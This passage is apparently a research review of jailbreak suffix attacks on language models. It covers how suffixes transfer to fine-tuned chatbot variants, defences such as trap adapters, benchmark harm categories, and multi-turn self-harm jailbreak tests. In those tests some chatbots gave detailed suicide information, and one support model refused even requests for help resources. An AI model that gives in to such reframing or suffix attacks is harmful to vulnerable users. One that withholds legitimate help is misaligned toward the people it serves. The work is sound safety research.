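A chatbot limited to certain subjects has a second reason to refuse a harmful request that is off-topic. If a separate classifier enforces the limit, the suffix must also get past the classifier. If the limit is only a sentence in the system prompt, a suffix that makes the model start by agreeing may overcome both reasons for refusal. The limit does not protect against harmful requests within the permitted subjects, such as asking a pharmacy's chatbot how to poison someone.

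Most of this is inferred from how suffixes work. Researchers have measured the effect of changed weights far more thoroughly than that of the other changes.

### How many suffixes survive fine-tuning

*One Leak Away* first appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised and extended. In the revised version, the researchers started with eight open chat models from 2023 and 2024, most with seven or eight billion parameters. They call these models "pretrained", although all eight had already had safety training. They fine-tuned each model separately on five datasets: two of general instructions (Alpaca and Dolly), two of programming tasks (CodeAlpaca and CodeEvol) and one of maths problems (GSM8K). None of the 40 resulting variants was specialised for medicine, law or customer service.

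The researchers count a prompt as transferred only if it works on both the source model and the variant. For N prompts, the transfer success rate is

TSR = (1/N) Σ J_source(i) · J_variant(i),

where J is 1 if the HarmBench classifier judges the response to prompt i harmful, and 0 otherwise. The TSR therefore cannot exceed the success rate on the source. If 40 of 100 prompts work on the source and ten of those also work on the variant, the TSR is 10%, although a quarter of the working prompts survived.

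The table gives their results for GCG on HarmBench requests, averaged over the five variants of each source. Survival is the transfer rate divided by the success rate on the source. The next column gives results from a new GCG search run directly on each variant, and the last gives results from prompts optimised jointly on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B.

| Source model | Success on the source | Transfer to its variants | Survival | New search on each variant | Prompts from Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B |
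|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47% | 25% | 53% | 49% | 38% |
| Llama-2-13B | 28% | 12% | 41% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 24% | 36% | 70% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 63% | 25% | 40% | 65% | 24% |
| Qwen-7B | 56% | 17% | 30% | 57% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 31% | 49% | 62% | 3% |
| Gemma-7B | 41% | 16% | 40% | 42% | 11% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70% | 41% | 58% | 69% | 21% |

Even this light fine-tuning, on data unrelated to safety, stopped between 42% and 70% of the working prompts. A new search still succeeded about as often on the variants as on the source models, but many variants needed a different suffix.

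Survival also varied with the set of requests. On Llama-2-7B, it was 53% with HarmBench, 45% with MaliciousInstruct, and 70% with the AdvBench requests in the paper's first version.

Losing more than half of the working suffixes may matter little to an attacker with many tries. Suppose that each suffix from a generator works 5% of the time on the source model and that 40% of those successes survive fine-tuning, so each try has a 2% chance of working on the variant. If tries are independent and requests equally difficult, 100 tries break 99% of requests on the source and 87% on the variant, while ten tries break 40% and 18%. The researchers measured survival for GCG prompts made for one request each, so a generator's suffixes might survive more or less often.

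### Own source against unrelated source

The researchers also tried each source model's GCG prompts on variants of the other models. They report that prompts from a variant's own source transferred best and prompts from other sources did much worse. The results for the joint prompts, in the last column of the table, mostly fit this pattern. Leaving out Llama-2-7B, on which the joint prompts were partly optimised, they worked on 10% of requests on average, compared with 24% for prompts from the variants' own sources.

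DeepSeek is an exception. Its variants were about as vulnerable to the joint prompts as to DeepSeek's own, at 24% and 25%. On the Llama-2-7B variants, the joint prompts were more effective than those optimised on Llama-2-7B alone, at 38% and 25%. Vicuna-7B is itself fine-tuned from Llama 2, so the joint search may have favoured suffixes that still work after fine-tuning.

Belonging to the same model family is not enough for prompts to transfer. The joint prompts worked on only 1% of requests to the variants of Llama-2-13B, a larger model that Meta trained in the same way as Llama-2-7B. Meade and colleagues likewise found no transfer between these two sizes. Unlike a variant, a model of another size does not share the source model's weights.

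The researchers also built a stronger attack that steers the search towards prompts whose activations in the source model resemble those of prompts known to transfer. Its average transfer rates on AdvBench requests were 63% to 89%. In the first version, they used this attack for a sharper test of lineage on the five variants of Llama-2-7B. Prompts from Llama-2-7B worked on 54% to 69% of requests, compared with 0% to 4% for prompts from five other models, including Llama-2-13B. The search in that version could check candidates against the target while running, so the higher figures are not single-try success rates.

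Using the stronger attack, the researchers also tested some of the other changes that specialisation brings:

- Adapters gave results comparable to full fine-tuning for models of seven and 13 billion parameters. On 70-billion-parameter Llama models fine-tuned with adapters, transfer was 52% to 64%.
- Changing the format in which the fine-tuning data presented instructions moved the rate from 69% to 73% on one Llama-2-7B variant.
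- A system prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly lowered the average over all eight groups from 76% to 70%. The largest drop was on Qwen2.5, from 86% to 67%.
- Adding 1,000 examples of refused harmful requests to the fine-tuning data lowered the average from 76% to 65%.

An operator who fine-tunes a public model and adds a cautious system prompt therefore cannot expect either step to remove the weakness. However, these results come from a single attack designed to survive such changes. A system prompt might be more effective against ordinary GCG prompts, which already transfer far less often.

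Two annotators read 50 of the responses from one Llama-2-7B variant that had been counted as successful attacks. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37 and only vague or incomplete content in the other 13, so the transfer rates somewhat overstate what an attacker would gain.

### Predicting transfer from the source model

If a variant inherits its weaknesses from the source model, the source model's activations might predict which prompts will transfer. The researchers tested this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on those activations. Let h be the activation that a prompt produces in some layer of the source model. The probe learns weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for prompts that work on the variant and negative for the rest.

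The paper's first version trained probes on 250 GCG prompts for each of four source models. At the last layer, accuracy was 84% to 92% for the Llama-2-7B variants and 68% to 72% for the Llama-3-8B variants, with DeepSeek and Gemma in between. The revised version tested the probes on variants that had supplied no training data, which is closer to an attacker's position because an attacker would not have the target's results to learn from. In that test, accuracy for the Llama-2-7B variant trained on Alpaca was 77%, compared with 91% for the same kind of probe in the first version.

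The researchers conclude that the source model's activations already encode whether a prompt will transfer. However, given the counts in the first version, a probe could score well just by recognising which prompts had worked on the source model, without learning anything about what fine-tuning does to them. Of the 250 prompts for Llama-2-7B, 162 had failed on Llama-2-7B itself, and the researchers note that such prompts rarely work on a variant. On the Alpaca variant, 175 of the 250 failed. A test restricted to the 88 prompts that worked on the source model would separate the two explanations.

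The accuracies are also hard to interpret without knowing the test's mix of successful and failed prompts. On the Llama-3-8B variants, between 69% and 85% of prompts failed. If the test had the same mix, always predicting failure would match or beat the probe on most variants. The researchers balanced successes and failures when they tested a related probe. If they did so here, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the probe's 68% to 72% would be a real but modest improvement.

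Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak is on the source model and how similarly the source and target models represent the same text. They increased transfer by training the source model to imitate the target's answers to harmless prompts. A fine-tuned variant starts out very similar to the model it was tuned from, which would explain why jailbreaks transfer to it more than to an unrelated model. The imitation result also suggests that keeping the starting model's name secret gives limited protection, because an attacker may be able to make another model more similar to the chatbot using only its ordinary answers.

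### Adapters trained to resist suffixes

An adapter trained for that purpose can greatly change how a model responds to suffixes. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that draw a suffix search either into dead ends or towards suffixes containing tokens that the defender can recognise. They then ran five suffix attacks against three open models, using the 100 JailbreakBench requests. The average success rate was 53% without the adapters and reportedly close to zero with them.

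Du and colleagues give that success rate as below 0.01%, but the rates they list for each model and attack average about 1%. They also leave out every success whose suffix contains the recognisable tokens, reasoning that the defender can trace it. The attacks produced 124 harmful responses in 1,500 attempts, or about 8%, and 109 of these were traceable. An attack designed for transfer between models accounted for 91 of the 124. It succeeded in 30% of its attempts, but its reported success rate is zero because all 91 could be traced.

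A fall from 53% to 8% is still large. In *One Leak Away*, by contrast, ordinary adapters left variants about as exposed to transferred prompts as full fine-tuning did. Both teams used adapters of the same design and size, so the purpose of the training is a more likely explanation for the difference than the use of adapters, although the attacks and most of the models also differed. Du and colleagues ran these attacks on the adapted models themselves, so the rates do not show how many suffixes from the base model would still work after an adapter is added. Their results give no reason to expect protection from an adapter trained only on medical or legal text.

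Whoever prepares the source model can also reduce transfer before fine-tuning. The revised version of *One Leak Away* proposes altering the source model with a secret key. In variants fine-tuned from the altered model, average transfer of the stronger attack fell from 76% to 26%, with little loss of ability on ordinary tasks. An attacker who obtained the key could presumably repeat the alteration.

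### What fine-tuning does to refusal

A suffix can fail on a fine-tuned model even though fine-tuning has made the model less safe, because the model may now answer some harmful requests without a suffix. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal and that the choice of examples matters. In one study, researchers selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's activations or gradients, and fine-tuning on them made the model less safe.

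*Safety Offset Learning* examines when training a safety-trained model to answer harmless requests it wrongly refuses also makes it comply with harmful ones. The training data pairs harmless requests written for the study with harmless answers. Developers of specialised chatbots are likely to face this situation. For example, a company building a medical chatbot has good reason to train on such pairs, since pharmacists may need to discuss overdoses with it.

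The extent to which fine-tuning weakens refusal varies a great deal between studies. In *One Leak Away*, almost none of the plain AdvBench requests succeeded on any source model or variant, so the variants had kept their refusals and the successes in the transfer tests were due to the attack prompts. *RefusalGuard* (2026), by contrast, found that refusal deteriorated substantially when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned with ordinary adapters on MedQA, a set of medical questions and answers. Refusal deteriorated similarly with OpenOrca, a set of general instructions, so medical content was not the cause. Two of the study's three sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, contain the kind of plain request that the variants in *One Leak Away* still refused.

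The two findings may be compatible, since the models and data differed and *One Leak Away* fine-tuned its main variants with only one pass over the data. Still, a developer cannot assume either outcome for a new model and has to measure refusal before and after fine-tuning.

The largest reported effect is in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), which covers three models that take speech as input, four harmless datasets and two safety benchmarks. When the researchers chose training audio by its proximity in the model's representations, the success rate of harmful requests rose from single digits to as much as 87%. That is the worst of many cases, and an ordinary developer would not select data this way. The researchers also found that the fine-tuned models still detected harmful requests internally but no longer refused them. If text models behave similarly, fine-tuning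 may leave the recognition of harm intact but disturb its link to refusal, which the refusal direction helps to control.

### Tests of medical models

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with their general-purpose counterparts as controllers for robots that attend to patients. Medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit overall. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. For MedGemma, Google's medical model, the effect depended on the model's size.

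The researchers suggest that training on clinical questions rewards a model for complying with instructions, which weakens its refusals. That fits the MedQA result but doesn't explain why UltraMedical improved. From that improvement, they infer that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety if developers design for it. Published medical models also differ from their counterparts in much more than subject matter, including who trained them and how. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the medical data, though it can show that the label "medical" is a poor predictor of safety.

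How well a medical model refuses plain requests also does not show how well it resists a suffix. The variants in *One Leak Away* refused nearly every plain request but were still vulnerable to suffixes from their source model. A model with weakened refusals might answer so many plain requests that a suffix adds little. Researchers would have to measure success with and without the suffix to tell these cases apart, as Meade and colleagues did for general-purpose models.

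### What a test of a specialised chatbot would need

None of the experiments described so far tested a suffix generator on a deployed specialised chatbot, and none involved an attack on a legal or customer-service model. AmpleGCG, SALSA and the other generators were tested on general-purpose models. The fine-tuned variants were closer to a specialised product but lacked its retrieved documents, filters and subject limits. Multiplying the separate results would not give a reliable estimate of how often attacks succeed on such a product, because the layers may affect each other. For example, if a filter catches gibberish, it doesn't matter whether gibberish suffixes still work on the model behind it.

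A useful test would add the parts of the product one at a time and send the same prompts at each stage:

1. the public model that the developer started from;
2. the fine-tuned model with no system prompt;
3. the fine-tuned model with the operator's system prompt;
4. the same system with document retrieval;
5. the full deployment, with its filters and subject limits.

The suffixes would have to stay the same throughout. If the generator produced new ones at each stage, or learned from the answers, a change in the success rate could come from the suffixes instead of the product. The requests, number of tries, randomness of the answers and judge should also stay fixed, and the operator should not update the model during the test.

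Researchers should record every try and also report the success rate for small numbers of tries, since ASR@100 can stay high even when fine-tuning has stopped most suffixes from working.

Each stage would also need two comparisons. One would repeat the same requests without a suffix. The other would use suffixes from an unrelated source model, to show whether it matters which model the chatbot was fine-tuned from.

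The requests should include some within the chatbot's subject and some outside it. A pharmacy's chatbot may refuse to write malware because the request is off topic, so the refusal is little evidence of how it would handle a harmful question about medicines. The judge should therefore record whether the chatbot refused a request because it was harmful or because it was off topic, where the answer makes this clear.

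With only 100 requests, modest differences between two separate samples would be hard to detect. Using the same requests at every stage helps, because researchers can then count how many change from failure to success or back. Stages 2 to 4 require access to parts of the product that no user can reach. An outside attacker sees only the fifth stage, so researchers would need the operator's cooperation to explain a specialised chatbot's success rate as well as measure it.

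## How success varies with the harm category

An attack success rate averages over every request in a benchmark, so it mostly reflects the benchmark's most common kinds of harm. For a support chatbot like the charity's in the earlier example, requests about self-harm matter most, but the benchmarks researchers use to test suffix generators contain very few of them.

### What the benchmarks contain

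*Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to sort the 520 AdvBench requests into seven categories. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval around a measured success rate of 50% in each category.

| Category | Requests | Share of AdvBench | Interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 296 | 57% | 44% to 56% |
| Hate speech | 97 | 19% | 40% to 60% |
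| Malware | 44 | 8% | 36% to 64% |
| Fraud | 44 | 8% | 36% to 64% |
| Physical harm | 16 | 3% | 28% to 72% |
| Economic harm | 15 | 3% | 27% to 73% |
| Privacy violation | 8 | 2% | 22% to 78% |

These are Wilson intervals, the kind that Rajput and Subramanyam report for SALSA. For k successes on n requests, with z = 1.96, the interval is

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) · √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4).

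With eight successes on the 16 physical-harm requests, the 95% Wilson interval is centred on 9.92/19.84, or 50%. Its margin is 1.96/19.84 times the square root of 4.96, or 22 percentage points. Even if all 16 attempts failed, the interval would run from 0% to 19%.

Physical harm is the closest of the seven categories to self-harm, but the label does not separate self-harm from violence against others. An attack that failed on all 16 physical harm requests and succeeded on the other 504 would still have a success rate of 97%. Weighting the seven categories equally would lower that rate to 86%.

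The categories are debatable. Fraud and malware are usually illegal too, so another labeller might move many requests into the largest category. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026) uses a version of AdvBench with ten requests in each of ten categories, including terrorism and social injustice.

Smaller samples make the problem worse. A random sample of 100 AdvBench requests would contain about three of the 16 on physical harm. A random sample of 50, the number used in several tests of OpenAI's models, would have about a one in five chance of containing none of them.

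MaliciousInstruct has no self-harm category. The ten categories that Rajput and Subramanyam list cover ways of hurting other people, such as cyberbullying and damage to someone's reputation; crimes over money or property, such as theft and tax evasion; and sabotage, hacking and illegal drugs. SALSA's success rate on this set was 85% under the stricter judge, so it failed on 15 of the 100 requests. Each category has ten requests, so those failures could include every request in one category.

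Larger collections can also lose self-harm as a separate category during analysis. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 2,622 prompts from the MultiBreak benchmark. The researchers dropped two categories with 18 and 26 prompts and merged five other sparse categories into larger neighbouring ones. They merged self-harm into hate speech, so the paper's hate speech results combine two kinds of harm that a model may treat quite differently.

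*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) provides a more balanced set, with 24 requests for each of 11 kinds of harm, including suicide and self-harm.

### Why the kind of harm might matter

Safety training may cover some harms more thoroughly than others. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), which describes an attack on GPT-5.4, attributes the model's resistance to requests about violence, drugs and weapons to the large share of safety training examples that cover these topics. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it and OpenAI does not publish its training data.

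Requests may also differ in how strongly they activate the refusal direction. If self-harm requests activated it more than fraud requests, a suffix would have to reduce that activation by more to succeed. The evidence for this is weak even for individual requests, because the activation before a suffix is added predicted success on its own in only one of the four models that Ball and colleagues studied.

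In some categories, harmful requests resemble many harmless ones. A model can refuse nearly every request for a nerve agent recipe without inconveniencing many people. But people mention self-harm because they are worried about a friend, are describing their own past or want help, and a model that refused to discuss it at all would fail them. Developers therefore have to teach the model a finer distinction, which attackers may find easier to blur. But a model trained on many borderline examples might also recognise the harmful ones more reliably.

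The measured difference between harm categories depends on the number of tries. If each try independently succeeds 5% of the time on fraud requests and 1% of the time on self-harm requests, the success rates after ten tries are 40% and 10%. After 100 tries, they are 99% and 63%, and after 500, both are above 99%. An attack with many tries can therefore hide a fivefold difference in the success rate per try.

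*ECHO* (2026) describes a search that changes individual words of the request, and reports that the gain from trying more prompts was consistent across six HarmBench categories. On AdvBench requests to Gemma-3-12B, using the 25 best prompts for each request instead of only the best one raised the success rate from 53% to 82%.

### Results on recent models

Hoang and colleagues tested a single-prompt attack without a suffix on seven models available in early 2026, using all 520 AdvBench requests. The overall success rate ranged from 34% on GPT-5 to 99% on DeepSeek V3.2. They report uniformly high success across the seven categories on every model except GPT-5, where success was low in nearly every category and somewhat higher for malware. They present the category results in a chart without numerical values or uncertainty intervals.

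An overall success rate reveals little about a small category unless the attack succeeds on almost every request. On DeepSeek V3.2, the attack failed on only four requests, so it must have succeeded on at least 12 of the 16 physical-harm requests, or 75%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, its overall success rate was 94%, but it failed on 33 requests, which could have included all 16 physical-harm requests. The chart shows that it succeeded on at least one of them.

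Suffix attacks did far worse in the same study. GCG suffixes found on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on one of the 520 requests with GPT-5 Chat, one with DeepSeek V3.2 and none with the other five models. Two successes are too few to show a pattern by harm category.

Hoang and colleagues also tested a version of ADV-LLM, the generator that trains on its own successful suffixes. It succeeded on 29% of requests with DeepSeek V3.2, 11% with Qwen3-235B, and at most 1% with each of the other four models tested. Even on DeepSeek, comparing categories would be imprecise. At the overall rate of 29%, ADV-LLM would succeed on about five of the 16 physical-harm requests, and the interval for five successes runs from 14% to 56%.

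The closest thing to a category comparison for generators that make 100 tries comes from older target models. Kumar and colleagues measured success rates of 90% on AdvBench and 96% on MaliciousInstruct for AmpleGCG-Plus against Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023. SALSA had a higher success rate on AdvBench (96%) than on MaliciousInstruct (85%) against the larger Llama-2-13b-chat.

The first difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10). The second is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.01), but Rajput and Subramanyam used another research group's judging instructions for MaliciousInstruct. The two results do not consistently indicate that manipulation and fraud, which make up much of MaliciousInstruct, are easier or harder to elicit than the harms in AdvBench.

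Rajput and Subramanyam also tried SALSA on three newer open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B. It succeeded on all 100 AdvBench requests for each model, with 100 tries per request. A perfect score covers every category in the test set, but a typical selection of 100 requests would contain only about three involving physical harm. Three successes out of three give an interval from 44% to 100% for the success rate.

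### Disagreement over physical harm

*Involuntary In-Context Learning* reports the clearest differences between categories. The researchers tried 20 HarmBench requests on GPT-5.4, ten times each, and 48 of the 200 tries succeeded. If they rounded 12.5% and 2.5% down, only one way of dividing the 20 requests among the categories fits both their category percentages and the total of 48. The last two columns show that division.

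| Category | Success rate per try | Requests | Successful tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 75% | 2 | 15 of 20 |
| Illegal activity | 40% | 4 | 16 of 40 |
| Fraud | 33% | 3 | 10 of 30 |
| Weapons | 12% | 4 | 5 of 40 |
| Drugs | 3% | 3 | 1 of 30 |
| Violence | 2% | 4 | 1 of 40 |

The researchers call this a "severity gradient", in which social harms are much easier to elicit than physical ones. But the 75% rate for harassment comes from only two requests, and the 2% rate for violence from four. Even if both harassment requests succeeded more often than any of the four violence requests, randomly splitting six requests into groups of two and four would produce that order one time in 15. The gap between the rates is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from 60 tries.

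The interval reported for the overall success rate of 24%, 18.6% to 30.4%, also treats the 200 tries as independent. Tries at the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so the success rate on other requests is more uncertain than this interval implies.

Maple and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They sent their 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first unchanged and then rewritten by 11 attacks. The attacks raised the overall share of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%. The largest increases were for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, both physical harms.

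The two findings can both be correct, because an increase is different from a final rate. If models rarely answer unchanged requests about weapons, an attack can greatly increase how often they answer and still leave that rate below the rate for harassment. The two findings also come from different models, attacks and judges. Maple and colleagues keep their exact set of attacks secret, so their results don't show how suffixes in particular would perform.

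The way the researchers chose requests also affects their category results. They first tried about 12,000 requests on 12 models and kept only those that at least two models had answered unsafely. In each category, they then took the 75 requests that the most models had answered safely, and two reviewers picked 24 of them. Every category therefore contains requests that most models refuse but a few answer, which probably makes the categories look more alike than they would in a random sample.

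### Category or individual request

Each harm category is a group of requests, so the category can explain at most as much of the variation in success as the exact request does. Researchers can measure how much of the variation between requests the categories explain.

The GPT-5.4 results reveal little about how much success depends on the harm category. Category could account for anywhere from 37% to 97% of the variance in success rates between the 20 requests, depending on how the successes were distributed within each category. Sorting the requests at random into six groups of the same sizes would account for 26% on average, so the low end of that range is only slightly above chance.

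The best evidence for suffixes is indirect. In Ball and colleagues' regressions, similarity in meaning explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred, while differences between individual requests and suffixes explained more than half.

This shows that a suffix optimised for one fraud request has little special advantage on other fraud requests, but not that fraud is as hard to elicit as self-harm. If every suffix worked better on fraud, the regression would attribute this to the individual fraud requests, because it had no term for category. A direct test would be to add that term and check how much of the difference between requests remained. However, the 100 JailbreakBench requests fall into ten categories, so each category would have only about ten requests, even with 10,000 suffixes per model.

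### Judging different kinds of harm

A judge needs to define harm differently for each category. A response to a malware request does little damage unless it contains working code or useful instructions. A response about self-harm can be dangerous even without instructions if it encourages the person or presents self-harm as a reasonable choice.

Maple and colleagues score these two aspects separately, each from 0 to 2. Legitimisation measures whether the response presents the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it gives the user practical help. A response that condemns an act but explains how to carry it out scores 0 for legitimisation and 2 for enablement. A sympathetic response that endorses self-harm but describes no method scores 2 and 0. They then apply separate rules for each category to determine which scores count as a violation. For privacy and sexual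 content, only enablement counts.

Judges that score mainly on useful detail could miss the second kind of response. Under the StrongREJECT criteria that Nguyen and colleagues used, a short, vague message of encouragement might get 1 out of 5 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. Its total score would be 0.375, below their threshold of 0.5, so it would count as a failed attack.

The opposite error is also likely with self-harm. A judge that reacts to the topic could flag a good supportive answer that discusses the subject at length and with sympathy. Maple and colleagues found that language-model judges tended to flag safe responses as unsafe. If a judge did this more often in one category, many tries would make the chatbot look more vulnerable in that category. With independent errors and no real successes, false-alarm rates of 1% for self-harm and 0.1% for malware would produce apparent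 success rates of 63% and 10% over 100 tries.

Hoang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their tests of the seven models. On a set of 404 responses, it agreed with the majority verdict of three people 88% of the time. That figure is an average over many kinds of request, so the judge's accuracy for self-harm could be considerably higher or lower.

The choice of standard can also remove a category from the test. Maple and colleagues left out specialised advice on medical, legal, financial and electoral questions. Their standard allows full answers to such questions if the model adds a disclaimer, and they reasoned that anyone using a jailbreak would ignore the disclaimer. Their results therefore do not cover the questions that medical and legal chatbots mainly deal with.

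### How many requests a comparison needs

Each category has 24 requests. An attack that succeeds on five of them against a single model has a success rate of 21%, with an interval from 9% to 40%. Testing eight models with 11 attacks gives 2,112 attacked responses per category and a much more precise average for those 24 requests. Because the requests are the same, most of the uncertainty about how well they represent their category remains.

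Comparing many categories also produces differences by chance. Eleven categories form 55 pairs, so even if an attack worked equally well on all eleven, testing every pair with a 5% error rate would still produce about three false differences on average. Picking out the highest and lowest categories after seeing the results makes a chance difference especially likely.

Researchers would need nearly 100 requests in each category to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60%. ClearHarm, which *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* also uses, has 100 requests in total, with 25 each on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. In AdvBench, as labelled by GPT-4o-mini, only the illegal activity and hate speech categories have enough requests or nearly enough. Comparing self-harm with fraud would require about six times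 as many self-harm requests as AdvBench has for all physical harm, and more than twice as many fraud requests as it has now.

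## Self-harm requests and support chatbots

The benchmarks used to test suffix attacks contain few self-harm requests, so most evidence on this subject comes from separate research on chatbots and mental health. In that research, a simulated user asks about self-harm or describes distress in ordinary language, often over many turns, and a judge decides whether the chatbot's replies could do harm.

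### What counts as a safe response

When someone asks a chatbot for malware, the threat is to other people and a refusal is usually enough. But a user who asks about self-harm may be the person in danger, or may have a harmless reason for asking. In *Protecting well being of users*, its account of how it tests its Claude models on such conversations, Anthropic acknowledges that users' intentions are often ambiguous and the right response is not always clear.

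Messages about distress are also common. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), one in eight adolescents and young adults in the United States uses AI chatbots for some form of mental health support. A support chatbot like the charity's in the earlier example exists to answer such messages.

A safe response to a self-harm request withholds methods and anything else that would help the person act, and offers support and crisis resources such as a helpline. A bare refusal also withholds dangerous information, but it offers no support and may leave someone in crisis without knowing where to find help.

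A warm chatbot is not necessarily safe either. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested deployed chatbots with simulated users, including a teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. In one case, the chatbot's emotional closeness deepened the user's dependence and made suicidal thoughts seem normal. The researchers therefore assess whether a response enables harm, rather than only whether it is warm. They also flagged problems late in some conversations, at the 11th turn with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the 20th with Grok 4.3, which a test of single replies would miss.

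Judging conversations about self-harm requires clinical knowledge. Clinicians, suicide prevention experts and AI developers designed *VERA-MH*, which simulates conversations with a chatbot, scores them against a clinical rubric and combines the scores into a report. It covers only suicidal thoughts, because a narrow test can set more specific expectations than a general mental health test.

Chatbots can also be too cautious, as *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The paper compares Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support, with general-purpose models. Four of the paper's six authors, including the first, work for Slingshot AI.

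Researchers asked each model 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and counted how often it answered directly instead of turning to the user's feelings or to sources of help. Clinicians had rated the risk of each question in an earlier study. On the five questions in the "high" risk group, Ash never answered directly, while GPT-5 did so 34% of the time and GPT-5.1 79%.

But Ash also held back on some requests for help. Asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly in 25 of 100 tries, compared with 100 of 100 for GPT-5.1. When users said they were having suicidal thoughts themselves and wanted advice, Ash gave 93 direct answers and GPT-5.1 gave 80. Ash's low score on resources may be partly due to the judge's instructions, which gave referral to a helpline as an example of an indirect response. Stamatis and colleagues accept that directness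 alone does not measure safety, and that Ash's pattern could reflect either good judgment about risk or indiscriminate avoidance.

### Six chatbots and two fixed scripts

Schoene and Canca (2025), two researchers at Northeastern University, ran an early jailbreak test in this area. For *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, they wrote one script about self-harm and another about suicide. In each script, the user first states an intention to harm themselves. In later turns, the user claims a different, legitimate-sounding purpose for the same questions and asks for more detail, but never withdraws the original statement.

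They ran both scripts on six chatbots and recorded whether the safety measures held.

| Chatbot | Self-harm script | Suicide script |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o, paid | Failed | Failed |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o, free | Held | Held |
| Perplexity | Failed | Failed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Failed | Held |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Failed | Held |
| Pi | Held | Held |

Four of the six chatbots failed on self-harm and two on suicide. Paid ChatGPT and Perplexity failed most seriously, giving detailed and personalised information about suicide. A practising doctor reviewed the chatbots' claims and confirmed that the information could contribute to lethal harm. Schoene and Canca accept that much of this information is available in research literature, but argue that the chatbots made it easier to find and understand.

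The other two failures were much milder. Gemini gave overviews of self-harm but refused to compile a detailed list. Claude gave only general information, without tools or explicit methods, and kept pointing out where to find help. Schoene and Canca set no threshold for failure, and Claude might have passed under a stricter definition of harmful content. They write in their introduction that five of the six chatbots failed at least one script, but their results show four.

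Six chatbots are too few to estimate how common the weakness was. If they were a random sample, four failures would give a 95% interval of 30% to 90% for the failure rate, and two failures would give 10% to 70%. The gap between self-harm and suicide comes from only two chatbots, Gemini and Claude, which failed one script but not the other. If the two subjects were equally hard to protect, two such chatbots would still fail the same script half the time.

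The free and paid versions of ChatGPT gave opposite results on both scripts, although both used GPT-4o. The account type may have mattered, but chatbot responses also vary between conversations, and Schoene and Canca do not report repeated runs that would separate the two explanations. In the free version, the conversation moved to a different model once the tester reached a usage limit.

Counting the test as a single attempt per chatbot leaves out the attempts needed to prepare the scripts, a problem similar to the one in suffix attacks. Schoene and Canca developed the scripts by trying different wordings and orders on several models and refining them. They also adjusted some prompts to fit a particular chatbot and stopped some conversations early when the chatbot kept refusing. The results therefore show what a script could do once it had been prepared.

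Schoene and Canca think the main fault is that the new purpose so easily displaced the user's stated intention. The chatbots seemed to retain the rest of the conversation, so they probably gave the later claim more weight than the earlier disclosure. Schoene and Canca propose that a disclosure of serious intent should trigger a protection that is hard to undo. Under such a rule, a support chatbot could keep talking with the user while still withholding self-harm methods.

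Schoene and Canca also recognise that users can get around this rule simply by not disclosing their intention. A chatbot can then judge the request only by its claimed purpose, and researchers and clinicians have legitimate reasons to ask similar questions. They suggest giving verified professionals access that other users lack. They doubt that one general-purpose chatbot can be safe for vulnerable people, resistant to misuse and useful to everyone at the same time.

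### One line of added context

Stamatis and colleagues tested a much smaller change, a single added line giving a harmless reason for the request. They first tried ten self-harm and suicide prompts without this line, 100 times each, on Ash and six general-purpose models, and then added it. The prompts came from a set by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. A judge based on GPT-4o counted a response as harmful if it encouraged self-harm, gave information that could enable it, or made it seem positive or normal.

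| Model | Harmful responses to the original prompts | With the added line | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 10.0% | +9.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% | +2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 13.0% | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% | +17.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% | +45.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 23.0% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 54.0% | +10.0 |

Ash had by far the lowest rate on the original prompts, but with the added line it was level with Gemini 3 Flash and only slightly ahead of GPT-5. GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had almost the same rate on the original prompts, but with the added line their rates ranged from 13% to 58%. A test that used only the original prompts would have made these three models look equally safe.

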